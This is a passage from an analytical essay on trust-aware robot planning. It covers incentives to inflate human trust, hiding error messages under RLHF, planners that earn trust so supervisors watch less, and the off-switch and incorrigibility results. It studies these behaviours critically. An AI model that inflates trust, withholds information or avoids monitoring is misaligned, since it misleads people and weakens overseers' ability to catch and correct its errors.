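The numbers below illustrate this for the wine glass. They are based on the rewards and sigmoid rule that Chen and colleagues published, and nobody has measured them with people.

Let *p* be the robot's reliability with the glass and *q* the person's estimate of it. With 3 points for a success and −9 for a failure, letting the robot try is worth 12*p* − 9 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. The person acts on *q*, however, and lets the robot try with probability S(12*q* − 9). The team's average payoff is therefore

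S(12*q* − 9) × (12*p* − 9).

The person's estimate determines how often the robot gets to try, and the robot's reliability determines what each try is worth.

Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time, so that each try is worth 0.6. A person with calibrated trust lets it try about 65% of the time, and the team earns 0.39. A person who is certain the robot will succeed lets it try 95% of the time, and the team earns 0.57. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of reliability:

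| Reliability | Payoff if the estimate is accurate | Payoff if the person is certain of success | Payoff if the person is certain of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.26 | −1.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 0.00 |

When the robot's reliability is above the threshold of 0.75, the payoff rises as the person becomes more confident in the robot, up to certainty, and when it is below the threshold, the payoff rises as the person becomes less confident. At a reliability of 0.7, the team does best if the person is sure that the robot will drop the glass, although that belief is also false.

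The formula does not compare *q* with *p*. If a person initially thinks the 80% reliable robot succeeds 70% of the time, raising the estimate to 80% corrects it and adds 0.17 to the payoff. Raising it again to 90% makes it too high and adds another 0.13. A planner that maximizes this payoff has an incentive to make both changes.

Inflating trust from an accurate level adds at most 0.22 points, for a robot that is about 84% reliable, and deflating it adds at most 0.28, for one that is about 64% reliable. These gains are modest, but a planner will still pursue them if they exceed the points lost in getting them, and moving the bottles first loses almost none. To deter the planner, a reward for accurate trust would have to exceed the gain.

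Reading *q* as what people believe is also a problem, because Chen and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire but inferred the success estimates from people's choices to intervene. Someone who keeps stopping a reliable robot may have an accurate estimate but choose erratically, or may choose sensibly given an estimate that is too low. In the second case, building confidence makes the estimate more accurate, at least at first. The published equations therefore show that an incentive to inflate trust can exist, but not how often real people create one.

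### Noisy and overcautious people

The incentive disappears if the person always takes the better option, because misleading them can never raise the team's payoff. If the robot is 80% reliable, a person who knows this lets it try every time, and the team earns 0.6. Convincing them that it is 100% reliable changes nothing. If the robot is 70% reliable, a person who knows this intervenes every time, and misleading them into letting it try lowers the team's payoff by 0.6.

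Inflating trust doesn't always lower the team's payoff, though. Any estimate above 0.75 leads to the same choice, so the team earns as much with a person who is certain as with one whose estimate is accurate. A perfectly rational partner removes the reward for inflating trust without adding a penalty.

The 0.18-point gain at 80% reliability comes from the noise in the sigmoid rule. The person with calibrated trust stops the robot 35% of the time, even though letting it try is better. False certainty cuts those mistaken interventions to 5%. If people were five times as sensitive to the difference in payoff, the gain would shrink to 0.03. It would vanish if they ignored the payoff and chose at random, because their trust wouldn't affect their choice.

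A person's caution can create a stronger incentive to inflate trust than noise does. A cautious person might always let the robot try when they think it will succeed at least 90% of the time, and always intervene otherwise. If they accurately estimate its success rate at 80%, they intervene and the team earns nothing, but raising their estimate above 90% earns the team the full 0.6.

This helps the person if they are too nervous about the robot. But if the glass is an heirloom and they lose 27 points instead of 9 when it breaks, then 90% is the right threshold, and they lose 3 points on average each time the 80% reliable robot makes an attempt. A planner that still used the 9-point penalty would treat their justified caution as an obstacle.

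### Overconfident advice can improve decisions

The best evidence from people comes from a study of on-screen advice, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which art period a painting came from. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw an AI's answer and confidence on the same scale, and could then change their own. The "AI" answer was really the average answer of earlier participants.

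People underused the advice, especially when it was good:

| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art periods | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

The researchers trained a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the confidence levels that should lead to the best final answers. The AI's recommended answers stayed the same, but it appeared more confident than its record justified. The researchers then recruited 50 new participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated confidence levels.

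Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated the test with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for art and 1.7 points for cities. Across both countries the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009). It was larger where the advice was more accurate, as expected if exaggeration works by getting people to follow advice that is better than their own judgment.

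The experiment therefore supports the idea that a false signal can improve a team's results. It doesn't directly show inflated trust, because the researchers recorded people's answers but didn't ask how reliable they thought the AI was. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

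### People who know the robot's policy

Exaggeration raises trust only if people don't account for it. If a person knows the robot's policy and updates by Bayes' rule, no policy can make them more confident in the robot on average.

Suppose the robot tests its grip before reaching for the glass. Half the time the grip is sound and the robot is 90% reliable, and half the time it is worn and the robot is 50% reliable. Before learning anything, the person should estimate 70%. The robot can show a green light, and the person knows the rule it follows. The last column gives the team's payoff if the person then always takes the better option:

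| When the robot shows green | Estimate after green | Estimate after no green | Average estimate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the grip is sound | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.90 |
| If it is sound, and a third of the time if it is worn | 80% | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Always | 70% | – | 70% | 0.00 |

Showing green more often makes each green light less convincing, and the two effects cancel exactly. The person can still overestimate the robot on a particular day. Under the rule in the middle row, the person's estimate after a green light is 80%, which is far too high when the grip is worn and too low when it is sound. Honest signals also earn the most, because they let the person tell on which days the robot should try.

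Someone who takes every green light to mean a sound grip has no such protection. If the robot always shows green, this person estimates 90% every day, which is 20 points too high on average. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) describes a similar contrast in a plate-carrying game, where in one case a robot misleads a trusting human but not a Bayesian one.

Keeping the average fixed still leaves room to influence what people do. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out a theory of this, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) explains it with a standard example. A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor commits in advance to an investigation that reports guilt for every guilty defendant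 and for three in seven innocent ones. A report of guilt then implies a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty, so the judge convicts.

The conviction rate rises to 60%, twice what a perfect investigation would produce, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge's average estimate of the probability of guilt is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Following the report gives the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as acquitting everyone.

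The prosecutor wants convictions and the judge wants correct verdicts, so the prosecutor withholds information. The table above shows why the robot should reveal everything when it and the person want the same outcome and the person chooses well.

Peng and colleagues add the possibility that people discount what a machine signals. They call the discount "trust", although it is narrower than the attitude that Muir's questions measure. A person with trust *θ* forms the estimate

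(1 − *θ*) × original estimate + *θ* × Bayesian estimate.

At *θ* = 0 the person ignores the signal, and at *θ* = 1 they are fully Bayesian. Peng and colleagues prove that below some minimum trust, no signal can change what the person does. In the worn-grip example, the person's original estimate is 70%, an honest green light would raise a Bayesian's estimate to 90%, and the person needs 75% to let the robot try. The minimum trust is therefore (0.75 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.25. Anyone who gives the light less than a quarter of its proper weight will intervene even when the grip is sound.

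Discounting shrinks every change in the estimate by the same factor, so increases and decreases cancel and trust still can't be inflated on average. However, discounting makes a correct belief harder to produce.

Peng and colleagues simulated a self-driving car that edges forward at a crossing to persuade human drivers to be careful. The drivers initially think there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and their trust is 0.6. The car always edges forward when it intends to go, and does so about 22% of the time when it intends to stop. By the formula, a driver who sees the car edge forward estimates a 40% chance that it will go, which is just enough to make the driver cautious. The true chance is 53%. In the simulation, 38% of the drivers became cautious and nobody crashed.

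A version that assumed full trust edged forward too little to persuade the drivers and crashed in 20% of crossings. The car's payoff in this model depends only on whether the driver is careful, so it differs from the driver's payoff. No human drivers took part.

People can update their beliefs correctly and still choose badly. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studies persuasion of people who update correctly but choose noisily, and *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) also covers people who make mistakes in updating. The distinction matters here because noisy choosers who know the robot's policy and update correctly can't be made overconfident on average. In the worn-grip example with the sigmoid rule, honest green lights yield a payoff of 0.70, the partly honest rule yields 0.21, and a light that is always green yields −0.21.

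A trust-POMDP doesn't account for people knowing the robot's policy. That may be reasonable when someone meets a robot for the first time, but people who encounter it every day could learn how much trust its behavior warrants.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) criticize Peng and colleagues' approach for assuming that the human doesn't change. Their own planner tracks how a driver's view of the car develops over repeated lane merges and balances influencing the driver against keeping the car predictable. In their study with people, the planner matched the task performance of methods that behave unpredictably and earned significantly more trust. However, predictable behavior doesn't guarantee accurate trust, so drivers could still trust the car too much.

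### Trust that carries over between tasks

So far the robot could change the person's estimate for the glass directly. The table-clearing robot has to change it by handling other objects, which works only if success with a bottle makes people more confident about the glass.

Some trust can reasonably carry over from bottles to glasses, because a robot that handles bottles well probably has a good camera and a steady arm, which also help with glasses.

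Soh and colleagues studied how far trust spreads from one task to another. Participants first sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty, so each person's own view determined which tasks counted as similar. In both the household and driving experiments, the demonstrations changed trust even in tasks of the other type. The change was smaller than in similar tasks but statistically significant. For example, watching a robot pick things up affected how far people trusted it to find its way around a room.

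Soh and colleagues also compared people's trust in particular tasks with their answers to Muir's general questions about trust. For tasks of the same type and difficulty as the demonstration, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.94, so general trust accounts for about 87% of the differences between people. For tasks of another type, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6, so general trust accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of the differences. A single score is therefore a good summary only while the robot keeps doing the same kind of task.

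A planner that uses one score anyway can be rewarded for inflating trust, even for a task the robot shouldn't attempt. Suppose the robot is 90% reliable with the can and 70% reliable with the glass, and will reach for each once. With the earlier rewards, letting it try the can gains 1.4 on average, while letting it try the glass loses 0.6. A person with a separate, accurate estimate for each object earns the team 0.91 in total.

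If the person applies one estimate to both the can and the glass, an estimate of 70% earns 0.56, because they stop the robot too often at the can. At 90% the total is 0.61, and at 100% it is 0.66, the highest that any single estimate can produce. If the glass were the only task, the planner would have a reason to lower trust. With both tasks, the gain on the can outweighs the loss on the glass, and the person ends up certain that the robot won't drop the glass, even though it drops three in ten.

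Better models of trust would fix only part of this. Soh and colleagues built models in which trust varies with the task, and these predicted people's trust in new tasks better than single-score models did. A planner with such a model could raise a person's trust in the robot's handling of the can without changing their trust in its handling of the glass. But the payoff would still be highest when the person is certain that the robot will succeed with the can and fail with the glass, and neither belief is true.

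### When the robot is wrong about itself

All of these gains assume that the planner knows the robot's reliability. If the planner assumes 80% and the truth is 60%, each try costs 1.8 points instead of earning 0.6. These are the results for different beliefs on the person's side:

| What the person thinks | How often the robot gets to try | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, the truth | 14% | −0.26 |
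| 80%, the planner's mistaken figure | 65% | −1.16 |
| 100%, after the planner inflates trust | 95% | −1.71 |

A partner with accurate trust prevents most of the damage by stopping the robot six times out of seven. Inflated trust removes that protection. It gains 0.18 points when the planner is right about the robot, but loses 1.46 points relative to accurate trust when the planner is wrong.

In this model, a planner that allows for error in its estimate of the robot's reliability is more careful, but only up to a point. If the planner assigns a one in four chance to the lower figure, the robot's expected reliability is exactly 75%, and changing trust in either direction does not raise the expected payoff. With any smaller chance of error, inflating trust again has the higher expected payoff.

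This calculation also leaves out what the person can see. Suppose the robot always succeeds with a dry glass but only 60% of the time with a wet one, and half the glasses are wet. The robot can't tell wet glasses from dry ones and has only its average success rate of 80%. A person who looks at the glass and has an accurate estimate for each kind earns the team 1.30. A person who accepts the 80% figure and stops looking earns 0.39, and one who is certain of success every time earns 0.57.

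A planner that compares 0.57 with 0.39 will rate certainty as an improvement. It will leave out the 1.30 because it cannot represent knowledge that the person has and the robot lacks.

Research on AI advice has found the same problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which better-calibrated confidence scores failed to improve people's decisions. It cites an explanation by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez that if people have information the machine lacks, the machine's confidence should also be accurate at each level of the person's own confidence. For the glass, the robot's stated figure would have to be right both among the glasses the person feels sure about and among those the person doubts.

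This suggests another reading of the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Ordinary calibration may have done worse than exaggeration because it was too coarse. If so, a more informative signal, which they didn't test, might do better than either.

The difficulty would remain if a machine made the decision. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a system that assigns each case to a person or a machine needs information about where each performs better. It can't fully determine this when the person relies on something the system doesn't observe, such as water on the glass.

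### What theorems about shared rewards cover

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI assistant who share a reward that only the human knows at the start. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), examines whether such an assistant would ever limit what the human can see. An action counts as interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

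Several of Emmons and colleagues' results match the conditions above. A human who knows the assistant's policy and how the game works can form calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes. This generalizes the green-light result, and it is why they call the behavior interference instead of deception.

They also prove that every such game has a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole withholds nothing. So if the human responds as well as possible, the assistant can be open without lowering the team's payoff. There may still be other best pairs in which the assistant withholds something. Similarly, with the rational partner in the glass example, inflating trust didn't raise the payoff, but it didn't lower it either.

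The theorem about noisy people applies only partly here. Emmons and colleagues show that noisy choices can make it worthwhile to withhold information even from a human with calibrated beliefs. In their example, a person must pick the better of two settings for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual reveals the exact value, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better. Under the sigmoid rule, people earn an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they choose more carelessly when they read that the difference is small.

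The wine glass can produce the same effect. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be useless with glasses or 50% reliable. The person should intervene in both cases. If the person is told which case it is, the team loses 0.07 on average, because at 50% the person sometimes takes the risk. If the person is left with an estimate of 25%, the team loses only 0.015. That estimate is too high in one case and too low in the other, so the incentive is to be vague rather than to inflate trust.

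Other results concern motives that have little to do with trust. An assistant that knows which software versions will work, but can't speak, may hide the incompatible ones from a list. A person who knows this policy learns which versions are safe, even though each hidden item looks like lost information. If the assistant could send messages without limit or penalty, it wouldn't need to hide anything. An assistant may also change the options a person sees to learn preferences they wouldn't otherwise reveal.

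Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off with an assistant that could hide some of five products before a noisy human chose one. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, which amounts to making the choice for them. When the human chose well, hiding fewer was better, because the human also knew things the assistant didn't. An assistant with no private information lost reward with every product it hid, so noisy choices alone didn't justify interference in that case.

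None of these theorems covers the human in a trust-POMDP, who follows a fixed rule learned from data, doesn't consider the robot's policy and applies one trust score to every object. The theorems about openness concern the best *pair* of policies, in which the human's behavior fits the robot's, so they don't guarantee openness from a planner that only responds to a fixed human.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback when the human's beliefs can be wrong. This method trains an AI on people's judgments of which behavior is better. If people see only part of what happened, the training rewards whatever looks best to them. An AI that installs software may then learn to hide error messages, because the log looks better without them.

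Lang and colleagues say an AI engages in deceptive inflation when, compared with a reference policy, its policy makes people overestimate its results more and also rate those results higher. The researchers prove that if training selects a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy shows deceptive inflation, wasteful effort to look good, or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the situation fully determines what people see.

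Knowledge plays the same role here as in the glass example. If people knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, what looks best to them would be what is best, although Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. But their AI is rewarded for the human's impression, while the table-clearing robot loses 9 points for a broken glass whether or not anyone notices. Such a robot benefits from a false impression only through what the person does next.

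For that reason, their theorem doesn't apply to a planner that earns the team a higher payoff by inflating trust. It compares policies that look best with policies that are best, and here the misleading policy is the best one by the team's own payoff. Lang and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which an optimal policy still leaves people overestimating how well it did.

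## Planners that earn trust in order to be monitored less

In the table-clearing task, trust helps because the human lets the robot continue. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) examines another benefit, that the human stops watching. The human in its model is a supervisor who is responsible for the robot's work and can either monitor a task or do something else. A supervisor who watches may stop a plan that looks wrong but would have worked, so the robot can use more efficient plans when the supervisor watches less.

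### Explicable and optimal plans

The planner is for cases where the robot and the supervisor have different beliefs about the task. An explicable plan is one the supervisor expects because it is best according to the supervisor's beliefs. An optimal plan is best according to the robot's own model, and it may surprise the supervisor. The robot can sometimes make an optimal plan explicable by explaining it first, but explaining also takes effort.

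Zahedi and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover and its supervising astronaut. The rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples together, but the astronaut thinks it has to empty its store before taking another sample. If the rover has to collect two metal samples, the explicable plan includes emptying the store in between, and the optimal plan skips that step. An astronaut who watches the optimal plan sees the rover do something they thought was impossible.

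### Planning over levels of trust

The planner divides trust into four levels, with values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76 in the rover example. It assumes the robot knows the current level, for instance by asking the supervisor, so the model is a Markov decision process with no hidden state. The chance that the supervisor monitors a task is 1 minus the trust value.

In the rover example, trust changes according to these rules:

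- After an explicable plan, trust rises by one level, whether or not the supervisor watched.
- After an optimal plan that nobody watched, trust also rises by one level, because the supervisor learns that the robot reached its goal.
- After an optimal plan that the supervisor watched, trust falls by one level.

When trust is 0.51, the supervisor monitors with probability 0.49. The optimal plan therefore raises trust to 0.76 with probability 0.51 and lowers it to 0.26 with probability 0.49. The explicable plan raises it to 0.76 for certain.

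If *ω* is the probability of monitoring, the average cost of a plan is

(1 − *ω*) × cost if nobody watches + *ω* × cost if the supervisor watches.

A supervisor who is watching stops an optimal plan partway through, so the plan's cost is the cost of the steps already taken plus a penalty for not reaching the goal.

In an invented example, the explicable plan always costs 10. The optimal plan costs 4 if nobody watches and 12 if the supervisor stops it. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are the best choices:

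| Trust | Chance of monitoring | Explicable plan | Optimal plan, on average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 12.0 | Explicable |
| 0.26 | 74% | 10 | 9.9 | Explicable |
| 0.51 | 49% | 10 | 7.9 | Explicable |
| 0.76 | 24% | 10 | 5.9 | Optimal |

At a trust of 0.51, the planner chooses the explicable plan, although its cost is 2.1 higher. The plan is certain to raise trust to the top level, where the supervisor rarely watches, and this reduces the cost of later tasks by 2.8.

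The rover's policy has the same pattern, with explicable plans at the three lower trust levels and the optimal plan at the top. Starting from the lowest level, its discounted cost is 179.34, which is 57% lower than the 415.89 for a rover that always uses explicable plans. Zahedi and colleagues calculated both costs from the model, without human participants.

By the same probabilities, a rover using the trust-aware planner would have top-level trust for about 81% of tasks in the long run, and the astronaut would watch 29% of all tasks. A rover that always used explicable plans would stay at the top level, and the astronaut would watch 24%. The trust-aware planner gives up some earned trust to use more efficient plans.

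### What a supervisor learns from an unwatched success

An unwatched optimal plan raises trust although nobody saw how the robot did the task, but that trust isn't necessarily inflated. If the supervisor is estimating how often the robot reaches its goal, a success is evidence whether or not anyone watched. In this model, watching can make the estimate worse, because the supervisor stops a plan that would have worked and never sees it succeed.

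But the supervisor may also care how the robot reaches the goal. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, models a robot that doesn't know exactly which safety rules its supervisor has in mind. Its less demanding plan is acceptable to some supervisors but breaks the rules of others. A supervisor loses most by not watching and finding out afterwards that the robot broke the rules. Under the 2023 model, such a plan would raise trust if it reached the goal and the supervisor didn't yet know about the broken rule.

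The supervisor also sees an unrepresentative sample of the robot's behavior. The robot uses explicable plans while trust is low and monitoring is frequent, then changes its behavior once monitoring is rare. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports a similar problem between people who played repeated trust games. Players behaved well when they knew in advance that their partner would monitor them and exploited the partner when they knew nobody would. The partners took the good behavior as a sign of trustworthiness and later misplaced their trust. A supervisor would make the same mistake by assuming that the trust-aware robot works the same way when unwatched, although the robot isn't exploiting anyone.

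The rules for how trust changes are also doubtful. In the doctoral dissertation *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, Zahedi (2023) points out that an explicable plan need not raise trust. A supervisor who expects a poor plan and then sees one has little reason to trust the robot more.

An experiment in the dissertation also conflicts with the rule that watching a surprising plan lowers trust. A robot had to put a purple block in a bowl, and 21 people watched it ignore one within easy reach, clear away some red blocks and take another purple block from underneath. Their trust went up (p = 0.02), apparently because the robot finished the job. Unlike the supervisors in the planning model, these people couldn't stop the robot before it succeeded.

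### The study with people

Zahedi and colleagues tested the planner with 79 people, nearly all of them engineering and computer science students. Each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds as it moved around a map to do tasks such as bringing coffee to a room. The robot's map differed from the one participants saw, so the robot's optimal route often looked impossible to them.

At the start of each round, participants chose between monitoring the robot and labeling images. A successful task earned them 100 points, and labeling earned another 100. They lost 200 points if the robot failed, but gained 50 if they were monitoring and stopped it. Someone who could always tell a bad plan from a good one would do better to label images if they thought the robot had more than a 60% chance of succeeding.

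After each round, participants answered Muir's four trust questions, and their average score, from 0 to 1, determined the next task. The trust-aware robot used explicable plans at the two lower levels of trust and optimal plans at the two higher ones. In the other groups, the robot always used explicable plans, always used optimal plans, or chose between them at random.

| Robot | People assigned | People analyzed | Final trust | Average total cost |
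|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 | 155.97 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | – | 3170.20 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 | – |
| Always optimal | 17 | 13 | 0.385 | – |

A dash means that the paper gives no figure in its text. The numbers of people analyzed follow from its test statistics.

Final trust was significantly higher with the trust-aware robot than with the always-optimal robot (p = 0.0008). It was also higher than with the random robot, but that result is less certain, because the p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.06 in a two-sided one. Trust didn't grow significantly faster with the always-explicable robot than with the trust-aware one, but that comparison included only 28 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

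The researchers excluded everyone who monitored in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot's behavior. That removed 27 of the 79 participants, including 44% of the always-explicable group and 25% of the trust-aware group. The robot's behavior affects how much people monitor, so the exclusions could have made the groups differ in ways unrelated to the planner. The exclusions also removed the people who monitored least, even though the planner's purpose is to reduce monitoring.

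The difference in cost is real, but it depends heavily on one task. The total adds the cost of the robot's routes to about three minutes for each round of monitoring. These are the route costs:

| Task, from lowest to highest trust | Explicable route | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 |

The always-explicable robot gained trust and reached the fourth task, where its route had a cost of 500 each time. Its total cost averaged 3,170, or about six rounds of that task. If the explicable route there had cost twice as much as the optimal one, as in the second and third tasks, the total would have been roughly 300.

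Zahedi and colleagues do not report a test comparing costs with the always-optimal robot. The total cost of that robot's routes over ten rounds could not have exceeded 190, and it may well have been the lowest, since the total includes no penalty for tasks that the supervisor stopped.

The statistics for cost also contain an error. The paper gives a *t* value of 9.63, which measures the difference between the two averages relative to its uncertainty, but the printed averages and standard deviations (4044.63 and 41.18) give about 3.2 for the people analyzed, or 3.7 for everyone assigned. A standard deviation of 4044.63 is impossible, because ten rounds can't cost more than about 5,030 in total. Replacing it with a third of its value, 1348.21, gives a *t* of exactly 9.63 with groups of 10 and 18. The standard deviation therefore seems to be the misprint, and the *t* value is probably right.

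The study supports the assumption that people monitor less as they trust more, though only on average. In the three groups without the trust-aware robot, the estimated chance of monitoring fell from 72% to 64%, 52% and 23% across four rising levels of trust. Zahedi reports a similar decline in data from 62 people who played the same game, but the correlation between trust and monitoring was only −0.21, so trust accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether people watched. A planner that predicts monitoring from trust alone will often be wrong about whether a given person will watch in a given round.

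Like the experiments with a table-clearing robot that never failed, this study can't show inflated trust. The researchers assumed that the robot's map was correct, so both of its routes always worked, and participants would have earned the most by never watching the robot.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on that assumption. They consider it "completely acceptable" to work toward complete trust because the robot's model of the task is correct, so a lack of monitoring shouldn't lead to catastrophe.

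This follows if the model is correct about everything the supervisor cares about, including side effects. But the main reason to have a supervisor is that the model might be wrong, and the planner reduces the supervision that could reveal the error. The supervisor would still notice an outright failure, because they learn whether the robot reached its goal, but they might miss damage along the way. As with the wine glass, a supervisor with accurate trust limits the harm when a robot misjudges itself, unlike one with complete trust.

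The dissertation's definition of appropriate trust has the same weakness. Zahedi calls trust appropriate when the person's estimate of success equals the probability that the robot's own model gives. If that model gives 95% but the robot succeeds 70% of the time, a person who estimates 95% has appropriate trust by this definition, although their trust is inflated.

Zahedi and colleagues suggest that a robot whose model may be wrong should be made uncertain about that model. The planner would include a small chance that an unwatched task fails, with a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust if it does. They didn't test this, but they say it could keep the robot from building complete trust, depending on the probabilities and the penalty.

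In the invented example, the best policy depends on how likely the robot thinks an accident is. Suppose any unwatched task might cause an accident with a cost of 1,000, which a watching supervisor would prevent. If the robot puts the chance of an accident at 0.1%, the best policy is the same as before. If it puts the chance at 1%, the best policy uses the explicable plan only at the lowest level of trust and the optimal plan at the other three. At a trust of 0.26, the two plans have almost the same cost, and the planner chooses the one that the supervisor will probably stop, because this lowers trust and keeps the supervisor watching.

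The robot then limits trust by surprising its supervisor, much as the table-clearing robot does by failing on purpose. It has no better way, since the model contains no action for asking the supervisor to watch. The method also works badly, because strange behavior can't lower trust when nobody is looking. Apart from the effect of the rare accidents, trust would still be at its top level for about a third of all tasks.

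The proposal draws on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that a plan is worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 9 on average if the human knows which case it is and always chooses well, because the human blocks the plan only when it is harmful. A robot that is uncertain about what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working.

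This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to trust-aware planning. In the off-switch game, the human sees the plan before the robot acts and knows something the robot doesn't. In trust-aware planning, a supervisor who is busy labeling images doesn't see the plan, and may have a worse map than the robot. Consulting the supervisor is less useful if they would block a good plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot's reason to defer weakens as the human's decisions get worse.

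Uncertainty also protects only against errors that the robot considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that has a one in ten chance of starting with a sign error in its reward function and doesn't allow for that possibility. If the robot has the error, it ignores an instruction to shut down, and half the time the human loses 50 points as a result. No strategy then gives the human a positive expected payoff. Programming the robot to obey the instruction raises the expected payoff to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations in which the human can give the instruction. A robot that earns enough trust to go unwatched avoids those situations, even if its planner isn't trying to escape control.

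### Monitoring at a fixed rate

Another solution is for the supervisor to monitor at a rate that doesn't depend on trust. The robot then can't reduce monitoring by earning trust, so it has no incentive to inflate trust. The rate still has to be high enough to affect the robot's choice of plan. In the invented example without accidents, the supervisor would have to watch at least 75% of tasks for the robot to choose the explicable plan.

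Sengupta and colleagues use game theory to find the lowest rate of monitoring that makes the safe plan a robot's best choice. In a delivery task that Zahedi tested with students, this rate was about a third of the time, or 10 of the safe plan's 29 steps. Thirteen participants who learned this number before they started ended up monitoring for close to 10 steps, while 13 others who had to find a strategy themselves ended up with a significantly different amount of monitoring. In a related experiment, 15 participants found a profitable strategy but then monitored even less, and the robot switched to the risky plan. People may therefore monitor too little even when a robot isn't trying to win their trust.

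### When checking disappears without a planner

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, August 2026) suggests that other people's behavior can have the same effect. It simulates 400 people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it first. The simulation has no robot or planner, and the AI's quality never changes.

The simulated people learn from experience how good the AI is. Checking an answer shows them how good it really was, while accepting it unchecked gives them weaker evidence that makes the AI look better than it is. Accepting answers unchecked also becomes more attractive the more of their peers they saw do so in the previous round.

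When the AI was weak and the tasks were hard, this peer feedback cut the share of decisions in which people checked the AI from 29.2% to 0.4%. Overreliance rose from 0.303 to 0.513. Biswas measures overreliance by how often people accept unchecked answers and how wrong those answers are.

The peer effect can be large because it adds directly to the appeal of skipping the check. At a moderate setting, if 80% of a person's peers skip it, the person's odds of skipping rather than checking are about 11 times as high as if none did. This happens even if the person's opinion of the AI stays the same, so checking can collapse without inflated trust. The size of the collapse depends on settings that Biswas chose to study the mechanism and did not estimate from real behavior.

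In a version of the simulation where people had almost stopped checking, making checking easier raised the share of decisions they checked only from 0.04 to 0.12. Weakening the influence of peers raised it to 0.17. When people could also see their peers checking, and this influenced them strongly, nearly everyone started checking again.

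## Trust repair after a failure

A person who keeps checking a robot will eventually see it fail. The planners described so far can restore lost trust only through the robot's next actions. A robot that can speak may restore some trust sooner, by saying a sentence or two before it attempts anything else.

Trust repair is the use of words or actions to restore trust after a failure. The examples in this table come from experiments with people:

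| Repair | Example | What the person can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | The robot noticed the failure |
| Promise | "I promise to be a better guide next time." | Little until the robot tries again |
| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake." | The fault lies elsewhere, if this is true |
| Explanation | A smudge on the camera caused the error | When the error might recur, if this is true |
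| Correction | The robot picks up a piece it had missed | The robot can detect and fix this error |

A planner can choose an apology or a promise like any other action, and delivering one takes almost no time or effort. These messages can raise trust without making the robot more reliable. That doesn't always inflate trust, because the failure may have led the person to underestimate the robot's reliability.

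A true explanation, a correction, or an honest report that the robot is only 60% confident about the next task all give the person evidence. How much evidence they give depends on the robot's rule for deciding what to say. Blaming the camera is informative about the cause if the robot does so only when the camera was dirty, but it carries no information if the robot does so after every failure.

### Competence and integrity

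The main distinction robot researchers draw between failures is whether they are failures of competence or of integrity. They took it from *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), a study of job applicants. Competence means having the skills a job requires, and integrity means keeping to principles that the other person accepts.

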